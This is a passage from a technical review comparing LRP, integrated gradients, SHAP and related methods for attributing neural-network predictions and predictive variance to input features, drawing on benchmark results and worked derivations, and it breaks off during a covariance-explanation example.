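The benchmark that Arras and colleagues published in 2020 uses images of three to ten geometric objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about the images, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For each of 39,761 such questions, the correct explanation is the set of pixels that show the object in question. The comparison uses only the 98.2% of questions that the network answered correctly. The table gives average results. In the last column, a score counts as correct if it falls on any object.

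| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

IG assigned almost no relevance to the background, so most of its errors fell on other objects. On harder questions involving several objects, mass accuracy was 0.82 for LRP and 0.67 for IG.

These are best-case numbers, because each method's settings were chosen using the benchmark itself. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't do that, and the settings made a large difference. IG reached 0.71 with the average colour of the images as its reference, but only 0.27 with a black image, which is the usual choice. The average colour is a grey close to the background's, so the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is nearly zero there and IG gives the background almost no attribution. LRP did best with a rule that passes on only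 positive contributions, similar to the z⁺ rule, and very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer.

The benchmark also assumes that the network bases its answer on the object in the question. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The mass accuracies were 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for IG, much the same as before, so the assumption seems reasonable. Some of the remaining error may come from the network, since the mass accuracies rose to 0.90 and 0.75 when it gave its answer a probability above 0.99999.

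### SHAP and the newer benchmarks

The 2020 comparison left out SHAP. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) tested KernelSHAP and IG, but not LRP, in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They remove part of the input, such as a bird's wings, and treat the drop in the model's output as that part's correct importance. Their main measure is the overlap between each method's scores and these importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

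On silhouettes of artificial birds, IG averaged 0.380 and KernelSHAP 0.342, with standard deviations larger than the averages. On a table with three features, they scored 0.642 and 0.601. Neither is clearly better. The plain gradient scored 0.980 on the table, but the test there favoured it, because "removing" a feature meant lowering it by one of a hundred levels, and the resulting change in the output is almost the gradient by definition. IG and KernelSHAP instead measured contributions relative to zero, so their scores of about 0.6 don't show how often they are wrong.

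KernelSHAP's worst result was an overlap of 0.007, on time series of up to 1,251 steps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the method failed because it treats every step as a separate feature, and that a small set of reference series may have made the result worse.

The ranking also depends on the measure. In *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark on tabular data, SHAP often ranked first. But on infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the effect of changing the input, the plain gradient ranked first in 45% of cases for neural networks.

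In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge to all three methods. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to identify the animal. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third none did. They scored performance on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

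The attributions showed little of this reliance. IG, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP gave the watermarked area about twice the average score per pixel in all three groups, including the networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 54% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than present but useless, explained 2% to 3%.

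The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence that a feature carries information about the target. The scores may still describe the networks accurately, because a network may react to a watermark it has never seen, and one trained with uninformative watermarks may need those pixels to recover the image underneath.

In a second, stronger test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones, but left the pictures themselves unchanged. They then trained new networks, which performed just as well. GradientSHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule now gave the bright watermark less than its usual share instead of more, and IG did the same in two of the three groups. Methods that multiply by a feature's value, or by its distance from a reference, can be expected to behave this way.

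### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The paper then compares six methods, including IG and KernelSHAP but not LRP. Its measures include feature agreement, which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only those shared features that are in the same position in both.

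One study compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest for a network that sorts news articles by topic. Eleven words is about a quarter of an average text, so two random selections would share about a quarter of their words. The plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, two closely related methods, shared 61%. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Over all words, the rank correlation between KernelSHAP and the other methods was only about 0.2 to 0.4.

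The methods appeared to agree more on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, partly because it has only seven features. Any two selections of five features from seven share at least three, so top-five feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Rank correlations over all seven features were still negative for some defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. Sampling error in KernelSHAP can't explain these negative correlations, because Krishna and colleagues ran it on all 128 combinations of features.

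The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on images. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, shared 95% of their top features when both scored whole segments of a photograph. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Two methods can sometimes disagree without either being wrong. For a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its weight w, while integrated gradients gives w(x − x′), where x is the feature's value and x′ is its reference value. A feature with a large weight and a value equal to the reference therefore ranks high by gradient and last by integrated gradients. But users rarely choose between methods by considering what each one computes. Of 14 practitioners who had encountered such disagreements in their own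 work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them.

### What a score cannot reveal

A feature can have a positive score even when raising it would lower the output, although many users read a positive score as a sign that the output would rise. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output is 0 at the reference x = 0 and 4 at the input x = 2. IG and SHAP must then give x a score of 4, whether the output follows a straight line with a slope of 2 or climbs to 6 at x = 1 and then falls by 2 per unit. Raising x slightly above 2 increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second.

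Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, as IG and SHAP are. A complete method's scores add up to the output minus its average over the reference. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. They also assume that at least part of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the model can behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood and vary freely outside it. ReLU networks are flexible enough to do this.

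Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any local behaviour. Suppose a user tries to tell from the score alone whether a model's output rises or falls near the input. Let p be the user's worst-case chance of recognising a rising output and q the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1, and a coin flip already achieves a sum of 1. The same limit applies to telling whether the output reacts at all to small changes in a feature.

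To test whether the worst case occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and varied single features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments, both at predicting the direction of the change in output and at finding the features to which the output was sensitive. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

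Despite this result, IG and SHAP scores still add up, by definition, to the difference between the output and its reference value. Apart from numerical error, a non-zero IG score still means that the output depends on the feature somewhere between the reference and the input. The same is true of a non-zero SHAP score if SHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones and the reference covers the values it uses. The theorem doesn't cover LRP because LRP scores need not add up to the difference from the reference value, but this is no evidence that LRP does better.

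A user with a local question can also change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough runs will give a reliable answer if the model's slope has a limit. Their example needs roughly 20,000 runs to vary ten features together, but varying one feature of one house takes far fewer.

The proof holds whatever the output represents. A positive score for age in a variance attribution therefore doesn't show that a slightly newer house would have a lower predicted variance, just as a positive score in a price attribution doesn't show that it would have a lower predicted price.

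### Faults that any output would show

Sarpong and Commey trace faults such as dependence on the reference to the assumptions built into each method. Those assumptions and several more mundane problems remain when a user switches from explaining the mean to explaining the variance.

IG's scores for single pixels are noisy. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions by how well the high-scoring pixels covered the lesion. Plain IG came last with 0.061. Averaging it over noisy copies of the image raised this to 0.117, and XRAI, which builds on IG but scores whole regions, reached 0.184. However, the outline of a lesion is only a rough guide to what the network uses, and measuring coverage favours methods that mark whole areas. The ranking also depended on the cut-off for a "high" score, and LIME overtook XRAI at a strict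 cut-off. Still, *Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar weakness in IG, which beat the plain gradient on all eight measures of quality but scored below SmoothGrad on every one.

The size of SHAP's sampling error depends on the function. In the earlier example of x₁² · x₂, x₁ adds either 4 or 0, depending on the order, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 2, as large as the Shapley value. The average of 25 draws has a standard error of 0.4, and halving that takes 100 draws. For a linear function with a fixed reference, each feature adds the same amount in every order, so there is no sampling error. A strongly curved variance may therefore need more samples than a nearly linear mean. This problem is not new, and the known remedy is to draw more samples. Krishna and colleagues increased the number until the scores stopped changing, which took 3,000 samples for a credit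 dataset with twenty features.

LRP has no such randomness, but its scores depend on the propagation rules used and on how the network's computation is divided into layers. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* warns that layers such as batch normalisation, which rescale a network's internal values, can change the explanation, and reports merging them with the preceding layers before applying LRP. Arras and colleagues tried the same step and found no improvement.

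A researcher would have to explain the mean and the variance from the same network, using the same rules, references and number of samples, to find out whether the variance causes errors of its own. If IG's mass accuracy is 0.7 for both, the variance has added no errors. If it is 0.9 for the mean and 0.5 for the variance, the variance is a plausible cause, but another possible cause is that the network learned the mean well and the variance badly.

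## Which method finds the real causes of noise when they are known?

Comparing LRP, IG and SHAP on uncertainty requires one network whose variance output all three explain, and data in which the causes of the noise are known. Iversen and colleagues met both conditions by generating the noise themselves, first in tabular data and then in images. SHAP found the causes best in the tabular data, while LRP did best on the images, where IG gave more of its score to the wrong digit than to the right one.

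In an earlier version of the work, *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Uncertainty using Variance Feature Attribution*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023) used only KernelSHAP. They advised users to choose a method for explaining the variance by the same criteria as for explaining the mean. The later experiments are relevant to that advice but don't settle whether it is right.

### Noise with a known cause

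The synthetic table has 41,500 rows and 75 features, all independent and standard normal. The mean is a weighted sum of 70 features, with random coefficients between −1 and 1. The other five features determine the size of the noise. Of the rows, 32,000 are for training the network, 8,000 for deciding when to stop training, and 1,500 for testing.

Iversen and colleagues use two noise models. In the simple one, the standard deviation of the noise is the absolute sum of the five noise features. The complex one is a second-degree polynomial with 21 terms: a constant, the five features, their five squares and their ten pairwise products. Each term has a random positive or negative coefficient between 0.5 and 1 in size. To get σ, they add a small random error to the total and take the absolute value. The target's noise has a variance of 2σ² + 0.02.

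The complex noise has a variance of about 36, averaged over the possible coefficients, while the mean has a variance of about 23 across rows. Noise therefore accounts for more than half of the variation in the target, which probably makes the causes of the noise easier to find than in most real data.

No feature affects both the mean and the noise. Iversen and colleagues expect real features to overlap, but they keep the two groups apart so that wrong scores are easy to identify. For example, if floor area affects only the price, a high score for the variance must come from an error in the method or the network. If floor area affected both, the score alone would not be enough to identify an error. The network still computes both the mean and the variance from the last of its four hidden layers.

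The tables also include three real datasets: 1,599 red wines with 11 features, 13,750 rows of aircraft control data with 40 features (Ailerons), and 21,790 law students with four features (LSAT). Since nobody knows what causes the noise in these data, Iversen and colleagues added five random features to each dataset, generated noise that depends on those features, and added it to the target. For the complex noise model, they also copied every training row 50 times, with new noise features and new noise for each copy. This turned the roughly 1,100 wines in the training set into about 56,000 rows.

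The added features may not be the only causes of noise in these three datasets. For instance, wine tasters might disagree more about strong wines. Alcohol content would then be a real cause of the variance, but a method that attributed variance to it would score lower.

All of these networks output a Gaussian distribution, which suits the purpose because its variance can change independently of its mean. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so attributing the variance would only repeat the attribution of the mean.

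### CLUE, the main competitor

Antorán and colleagues published CLUE, short for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, in 2021. It starts with a variational autoencoder, a second network that compresses each input into a short code and rebuilds a realistic input from that code. To explain an uncertain input x, CLUE searches for a code z that makes the following sum small:

uncertainty of D(z) + distance between D(z) and x

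where D(z) is the input rebuilt from z. For a house with an uncertain price, the result is a similar, realistic house whose price the model predicts with more confidence.

Iversen and colleagues turn this into an attribution by taking the absolute difference between the two inputs for each feature. If the search changes the building year a lot but not the floor area, the building year gets a high score. Each score is a distance, not an amount of variance, so the scores don't add up to any particular quantity.

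CLUE is also slow because it runs a separate search for every input. In the 2023 version of the study, it took 1,012 seconds, compared with 81 for KernelSHAP. Iversen and colleagues also note in that version that Antorán's group focused on Bayesian networks, whose weights are probability distributions. CLUE was therefore not mainly meant for ordinary networks with a variance output.

### Results on the tables

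The table below gives the local relevance rank accuracy, here the share of the five noise features that appear among an input's five highest scores. Iversen and colleagues averaged it over all test inputs and five splits of the data. InfoSHAP, in the last column, applies SHAP to a second model that predicts the size of the first model's errors. The column for guessing is calculated from the number of features, since five random picks out of 75 contain, on average, one fifteenth of the noise features.

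| Data and noise model | Guessing | LRP | IG | SHAP | CLUE | InfoSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, simple | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, complex | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Red wine, simple | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Red wine, complex | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Ailerons, simple | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
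| Ailerons, complex | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| LSAT, simple | at most 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| LSAT, complex | at most 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

SHAP comes first or ties for first in every row. On the complex synthetic data, it places an average of 3.5 of the five noise features in the top five, while LRP and IG place about two. SHAP's lead over LRP and IG is much larger than the variation between splits, since all three methods have standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.06. The lead is smallest on Ailerons with simple noise, where SHAP scores 0.88 and IG 0.81.

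Relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls on the noise features, shows the same pattern. On the synthetic data with simple noise, it is 0.75 for SHAP, 0.50 for IG and 0.49 for LRP. With complex noise, it falls to 0.44, 0.25 and 0.26 respectively, so even SHAP gives more than half of its total score to features unrelated to the noise.

Complex noise lowers rank accuracy more for LRP and IG than for SHAP. On the synthetic data, rank accuracy falls by 0.15 for SHAP, 0.34 for LRP and 0.37 for IG when the noise goes from simple to complex. This can't be confirmed on the real datasets, because their complex setting also has 50 times as many training rows. That is presumably why SHAP does better on red wine with complex noise than with simple noise.

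The results for InfoSHAP are useful evidence about Shapley values, although it explains a different kind of model, made of decision trees. It does worse than LRP and IG in all four simple settings but better than both in all four complex settings, where it ties with SHAP on Ailerons and LSAT. SHAP and InfoSHAP, which are both based on Shapley values, therefore take the top two places in every complex setting.

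CLUE scores no better than guessing on the synthetic data, possibly in part because of how the data was designed. An autoencoder compresses inputs by using relations between features, but the 75 features in this data are independent. The rebuilt input would therefore differ from the original in every feature, and those differences would hide the ones that matter.

All these tests compare attributions with the known causes of noise in the data, but an attribution describes the network. LRP, IG and SHAP explained the same networks, so a network that missed the noise features would have lowered all three scores. It is harder to rule out that the variance outputs depended slightly on some of the 70 mean features, for instance where the network fitted the mean badly. A method that correctly reported this dependence would score lower. SHAP's lead shows that it is better at recovering the causes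 of the noise, which is what most users want, but it is weaker evidence that SHAP describes the network more accurately.

The two accuracy measures also don't check signs, so a method's score would not drop if it reported that a feature lowers the variance when the feature actually raises it. Starting LRP from the variance instead of from the number before the final transformation can cause this error.

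### Single inputs and whole datasets

All three methods do far better at finding the general causes of noise in a dataset. Iversen and colleagues averaged the absolute scores on the synthetic data over three groups of 200 inputs: those with the highest predicted variance, a random selection, and those with the lowest. The table gives the rank accuracy of these averages, then the mass accuracy.

| Inputs | LRP | IG | SHAP | CLUE | InfoSHAP |
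|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 1.00 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.11 |
| Random | 0.97 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.55 / 0.10 |
| Lowest variance | 1.00 / 0.23 | 0.98 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 0.62 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.11 |

LRP, IG and SHAP find the five noise features almost perfectly in all three groups, but a method can do this and still fail on many single inputs. Suppose a noise feature scores 0 for one house and 6 for another, while an irrelevant feature scores 0.5 for both. The noise feature correctly ranks higher on average, at 3 against 0.5, but it ranks lower for the first house. A data scientist who wants to know which features generally make a model uncertain could therefore use any of the three methods, while the choice matters more to a buyer asking about one house.

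In the bottom row, which covers the inputs about which the network is most certain, SHAP puts 0.62 of its mass on the noise features, compared with 0.23 for LRP and 0.19 for IG. Iversen and colleagues conclude from the good rank accuracy in this row that VFA can also explain why a model is certain. This conclusion needs qualification for LRP and IG, because about four-fifths of their mass falls on irrelevant features.

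CLUE fails completely on the same inputs, as expected. It looks for a less uncertain version of the input, and there is little to find if the model is already certain.

### Why SHAP may have the advantage on tables

The most likely cause of the gap is the choice of reference, though this is an inference that Iversen and colleagues did not test. In the earlier example with variance 1 + x₁² + x₂², SHAP can explain an unusually low variance because it compares the input with the data, but IG with a reference of zero cannot. The same happens with noise like that in the benchmark.

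Suppose the standard deviation is |s|, where s = u₁ + … + u₅ is the sum of the five noise features. The variance is then s², which averages 5 over the data. The IG score of feature i is uᵢ · s with a reference of zero, and its SHAP score is uᵢ · s − 1 with the data as the reference.

For an input with noise features (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 6 and the variance is 36. IG gives scores of 12, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and SHAP gives 11, 5, 5, 5 and 5. For (2, −2, 1, −1, 0), the sum and the variance are both zero. IG gives every feature a score of zero, and SHAP gives every feature −1.

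A trained network is never exact, so the 70 irrelevant features also receive small scores. If each receives 0.05, they add up to 3.5. The noise features then account for 91% of the mass under IG and 90% under SHAP for the first input, but none under IG and 59% under SHAP for the second. In the benchmark, the two methods likewise give the noise features nearly equal shares for the most uncertain inputs and very different shares for the most certain ones.

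The reference could also explain part of the gap on ordinary inputs. In this noise model, the product uᵢ · s lies within 0.1 of zero for about 13% of inputs, because a small value of either factor can make the product small. IG then gives a true cause of noise almost no score, and an irrelevant feature can easily score higher. A SHAP score is that close to zero only when the product lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which happens for about 3% of inputs.

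LRP has the same weakness, even though it uses no reference. Under its usual rules, a feature with a value of zero receives no relevance, and in the synthetic table zero is the average value. A noise feature at its average still helps determine the variance, but neither LRP nor IG with a reference of zero can give it a nonzero score. This would also explain why LRP and IG, which work in very different ways, are never more than 0.03 apart in the table of rank accuracies.

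The explanation depends on settings that the paper doesn't report: the reference for IG, the rules for LRP, and the inputs KernelSHAP used to fill in unknown features. If KernelSHAP used only the average input, its reference was also close to zero and the gap must have another cause. Iversen and colleagues have published their code, so it would be easy to test the explanation directly by running IG on the same networks with references drawn from the data. If IG then performs as well as SHAP, the reference was the cause.

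Iversen and colleagues conclude more generally that the choice of method strongly affects the quality of the explanation. If the inference above is right, much of that effect comes from a setting that IG users can change.

### Stability

To measure stability, Iversen and colleagues took 200 test inputs from each dataset and perturbed each one 100 times, moving every feature by a random amount within a window 2% as wide as the feature's range in the training data. They then computed the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input. Most of the LSAT features are categories, which can't be moved by 2%, so for that dataset they compared each student with similar students in the test set.

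SHAP and IG were generally more stable than LRP, CLUE and InfoSHAP, though the order differed between datasets. The estimates were so spread out that the scale of the published plot runs from 1 to a million.

LRP's result may follow from how it computes scores. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and LRP's scores depend on which piece contains the input, so a small step into the next piece can change them abruptly. IG averages over all the pieces between the reference and the input, and SHAP averages over many partly replaced inputs, so crossing a single boundary affects their scores less. KernelSHAP's random sampling, however, should worsen its result here. Unless both runs use the same random draws, sampling error alone changes the scores, and dividing by a tiny distance magnifies the error.

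However, the estimate depends on the size of the scores as well as their stability. If one method's scores are twice as large as another's for every input, its estimate is also twice as large. LRP can give larger scores than IG for the same curved variance function, so LRP may appear less stable partly because its scores are larger.

### Why perturbing three features hardly separates the methods

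The faithfulness test checks whether the features with high scores matter to the uncertainty estimate. A useful variance output should be high where the prediction is far off, so Iversen and colleagues compute the rank correlation between the predicted variances and the squared errors. They then find the three features with the highest average absolute score, add standard normal noise to them in every test input, and compute the variances again. If these features matter, the new variances should correlate less with the original errors. The table gives the average change in correlation over 12 splits. The test uses the real datasets except LSAT, without added noise features.

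| Method | Red wine | Ailerons | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | −0.004 | −0.083 | −0.154 |
| IG | −0.001 | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| SHAP | 0.003 | −0.171 | −0.158 |
| InfoSHAP | −0.001 | −0.099 | −0.082 |
| CLUE | 0.000 | −0.025 | −0.009 |

LRP, IG and SHAP score almost the same on the synthetic data, with standard deviations of about 0.03, although they differed greatly in local accuracy. The test misses this difference because it uses attributions only to choose three features for the whole dataset. It doesn't use the scores for single inputs, or their signs or sizes.

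All three methods rank the five noise features highest globally, so each method's three features come from the same five, which allows only ten possible sets. When two methods choose the same set, the test changes the same inputs in the same way for both, and the results can differ only through the random noise. A method that found the right features on average but was wrong on every second input could still get a perfect result.

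This undermines the paper's practical advice to choose a method by its faithfulness on withheld data. IG has a narrow lead in faithfulness on the synthetic data, so someone following the advice would choose it, although under complex noise it finds little more than half as many of the noise features per input as SHAP does.

The test can distinguish methods whose global rankings differ. On Ailerons the correlation falls by 0.171 for SHAP but only 0.083 for LRP. This gap is larger than either standard deviation, so the two methods must often have picked different features, and those SHAP picked mattered more. On red wine the correlation doesn't change for any method, which Iversen and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data. If the predicted variances hardly correlated with the errors to begin with, even a perfect explanation would have scored zero, because there was no correlation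 to lose.

The correlation with real errors also depends on both the quality of the explanation and the quality of the predicted variance. Suppose a network has wrongly learned that houses with green doors have uncertain prices. A correct attribution gives door colour a high score. Scrambling the door colours then makes the variances correlate more closely with the errors, so the correct attribution scores as unfaithful on the test.

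### White digits and grey digits

For images, Iversen and colleagues built a dataset called MNIST+U from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each of its 500,000 pictures shows a white digit and a grey digit in different corners of a black 64-by-64-pixel canvas. The picture's label is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the white digit and whose standard deviation is the grey digit. For a picture with a white 7 and a grey 2, a perfect variance output would be 4, and the pixels responsible for it would be those of the grey 2.

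The network differs from the one for the tables. It has two separate branches, one for the mean and one for the variance, each with two convolutional layers. The scoring counts all the pixels of the relevant digit, and a two-pixel margin around it, as correct.

The first two columns of the next table show the share of each method's total score that falls on each of the two digits. The rest of the score falls on the black background. The other columns show the rank accuracy for each digit.

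| Explained output and method | Mass on white digit | Mass on grey digit | Rank, white | Rank, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, LRP | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Variance, LRP | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Variance, IG | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Variance, SHAP | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Variance, InfoSHAP | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Variance, CLUE | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

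LRP is nearly perfect, while IG gives most of its score to the digit unrelated to the noise. SHAP gives the right digit about four times as much as the wrong one, but puts a third of its score on the background. Its results also vary widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.28 for the mass on the grey digit. CLUE does slightly better than IG here, although it did worse than IG on most of the tabular data. It was so slow that Iversen and colleagues ran it on only 40% of the test pictures.

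A small score for the white digit may be correct. If a white digit could equally be a 4 or a 9, the network's best prediction for the mean is 6.5, which is off by 2.5 either way. That adds 6.25 to the average squared error, and a well-trained variance output should rise accordingly. But most MNIST digits are easy to read, so such ambiguity can't explain a share of 0.62.

### What went wrong with IG on the images

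IG's two shares add up to 1.00 and have the same standard deviation, 0.15, so IG seems to have assigned no attribution to the background in any picture. Since IG assigns none to pixels that match the reference, the reference was almost certainly a black image, although the paper doesn't specify it.

With a black reference, IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, which favours the white digit. If the grey digit is half as bright as the white one, and the variance is equally sensitive to the pixels of both, the white digit receives two-thirds of the total, close to the observed 0.62. But the multiplication can't be the whole explanation, because if the variance didn't depend on the white digit at all, the gradient there would be zero and the digit would receive no attribution.

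IG's path from the black image to the real one may supply the missing sensitivity. The two digits differ only in brightness, and both brighten together along the path. At some point, the white digit is as bright as a grey digit normally is, while the grey digit is darker still. A network that recognises the noise digit by its absolute brightness would then mistake the white digit for the noise digit, and its variance would respond to it. IG would add these gradients to its explanation of the real image, in which the two digits are easy to tell apart. Nobody has tested this, and it would not apply to a network that looks only for the darker of the two digits.

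The measures may also exaggerate the failure. If half of the white digit's pixels have a score of +1 and the other half −1, the digit as a whole contributes nothing to the variance, but the unsigned measure counts the full size of every pixel's score. Iversen and colleagues cite earlier findings that IG on images tends to pick out individual pixels instead of the patterns that drive a prediction, which would be consistent with such scattered scores.

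### Why the ranking reverses

SHAP did much better than LRP on the tabular data and much worse on the images, but Iversen and colleagues used KernelSHAP for the tabular data and DeepSHAP for the images. On the images, KernelSHAP would have had to handle 4,096 separate pixels. DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values, so the image results are weak evidence of how well exact values would have done.

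The reference may have hurt DeepSHAP as much as it helped KernelSHAP. If the reference images came from the dataset, many of them had a digit in a corner that is empty in the picture being explained. DeepSHAP can then give the empty corner a score because it differs from the reference. This counts as an error in the benchmark, although it may reasonably explain why the picture's variance differs from the average. Without the background, 81% of SHAP's mass falls on the grey digit, compared with 97% for LRP.

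LRP, by contrast, gives little or no score to inputs with a value of zero. This helps it on MNIST+U, where zero means black background, which is irrelevant by definition. It was a disadvantage on the tabular data, where zero meant an average value of a relevant feature. A dataset with black digits on white paper might well give a different result.

LRP's rules may also have changed between the tables and the images. Arras and colleagues showed with rendered scenes that this alone could change its score a lot.

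The two-branch network used for MNIST+U probably made the task easier for every method, because the variance has its own branch. In the networks for tabular data, the mean and variance share hidden units, so relevance passed back through those units can end up on features that matter only to the mean. VFA is usually applied by adding one column of weights to the last layer of an existing network, which also makes the mean and variance share hidden units. The 2023 version of the study did this with a network that estimates people's ages from images of their faces. The explanations highlighted laugh lines and frowns as sources of uncertainty, which is plausible but could not be checked because the true sources were not known.

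### The missing comparison with the mean

LRP is the only method for which the study reports accuracy on both the mean and the variance. It put 0.96 of its relevance on the right digit for the mean and 0.94 for the variance, with rank accuracies of 0.84 and 0.77. On these pictures, LRP was nearly as accurate at explaining the uncertainty as at explaining the prediction.

No such comparison exists for IG or SHAP. For SHAP, the study plots the ten features that matter most to the mean of the synthetic table, and none of the five noise features is among them, but it gives no accuracy score to compare with the one for the variance. There are no results for IG on the mean, so its share of 0.38 on the grey digit could reflect a specific problem with variances, or IG might have done just as badly on the white digit when explaining the mean.

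Earlier results make the second possibility the more likely one. In the scenes of Arras and colleagues, IG with a black reference put only 0.27 of its mass on the right object when explaining ordinary predictions. So the 2023 advice to choose a method for the variance as one would for the mean may be sound, and IG with a black reference may be a poor choice for both. Running IG and DeepSHAP on the mean branch of the same network would answer the question and would need no new data or training.

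## What changes when uncertainty is disagreement among models?

Iversen and colleagues explained a variance that a single network had learned to output. LRP, IG and SHAP can explain an ensemble variance, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, in the same way. The ensemble variance also follows a fixed formula, which Bley and colleagues use to combine ordinary explanations of the individual networks into an explanation of their disagreement.

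### From products of predictions to a covariance

Suppose M networks make the predictions y₁ to y_M, with average ȳ. Multiplying out the squares in the ensemble variance gives

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)² = (1/M) Σₘ yₘ² − ȳ²

Since ȳ is the sum of all predictions divided by M, its square is also a sum of products of predictions. The whole variance can therefore be written as

s² = Σₘ Σₖ bₘₖ · yₘyₖ

where bₘₖ is 1/M − 1/M² if m and k are the same network and −1/M² if they are different. For two networks, this is y₁²/4 + y₂²/4 − y₁y₂/2. Predictions of 4 and 2 give 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

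To explain a weighted sum, it is enough to explain each term and add up the results with the same weights. That leaves the problem of explaining a product of two predictions. Let Rᵢₘ be the score of feature i for the prediction of network m, and suppose that the scores for each network add up to its prediction. Then

yₘyₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ RᵢₘRⱼₖ

Bley and colleagues assign each term RᵢₘRⱼₖ to the pair of features i and j. The explanation is therefore a matrix with one row and one column per feature, instead of a list of scores. Adding up the terms with the weights bₘₖ gives the entry for features i and j:

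Cᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (Rᵢₘ − R̄ᵢ)(Rⱼₘ − R̄ⱼ)

where R̄ᵢ is the average score of feature i over the networks. This is the covariance of the two features' scores, so the method is called a covariance explanation. In practice, a user explains each network's prediction separately and then computes how the scores vary across the networks. The version built on LRP is CovLRP. CovGI uses gradient × input, which multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each feature by the feature's value.

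The diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ is the variance of feature i's scores across the networks, so it is large if the networks disagree about what the feature contributes. An off-diagonal entry Cᵢⱼ describes an interaction between features i and j. It is positive if networks that score feature i unusually high also tend to score feature j unusually high, so that the disagreements reinforce each other, and negative if the disagreements partly cancel. If every network gives a feature the same score, its whole row and column are zero, however large that score is.

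The matrix's entries also add up to s², which is a conservation property. This is because each network's scores add up to its prediction, and the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts.

This property holds only if the scores account for the entire prediction. IG's scores add up to the prediction minus the network's output at the reference, so a matrix built on IG adds up to the variance of those differences. That equals s² if all the networks give the same output at the reference, but not in general. LRP causes a similar gap when it leaves relevance in the biases. Sampled versions of SHAP also introduce random errors that look like disagreement among the networks.

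### Two accounts of the same disagreement

A matrix is hard to read when there are many features, so Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps only the entries Cᵢᵢ and drops all interactions. The marginal summary keeps the interactions too and splits each one equally between its two features, which is the same as summing each row of the matrix.

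The two can disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the uncertainty. Suppose two linear models have weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the input is (2, 1). The first model predicts 4 and the second predicts 2. The average is 3 and the ensemble variance is 1. The features' scores are (4, 0) in the first model and (0, 2) in the second, with an average of (2, 1), so the covariance matrix is

C = [[4, −2], [−2, 1]]

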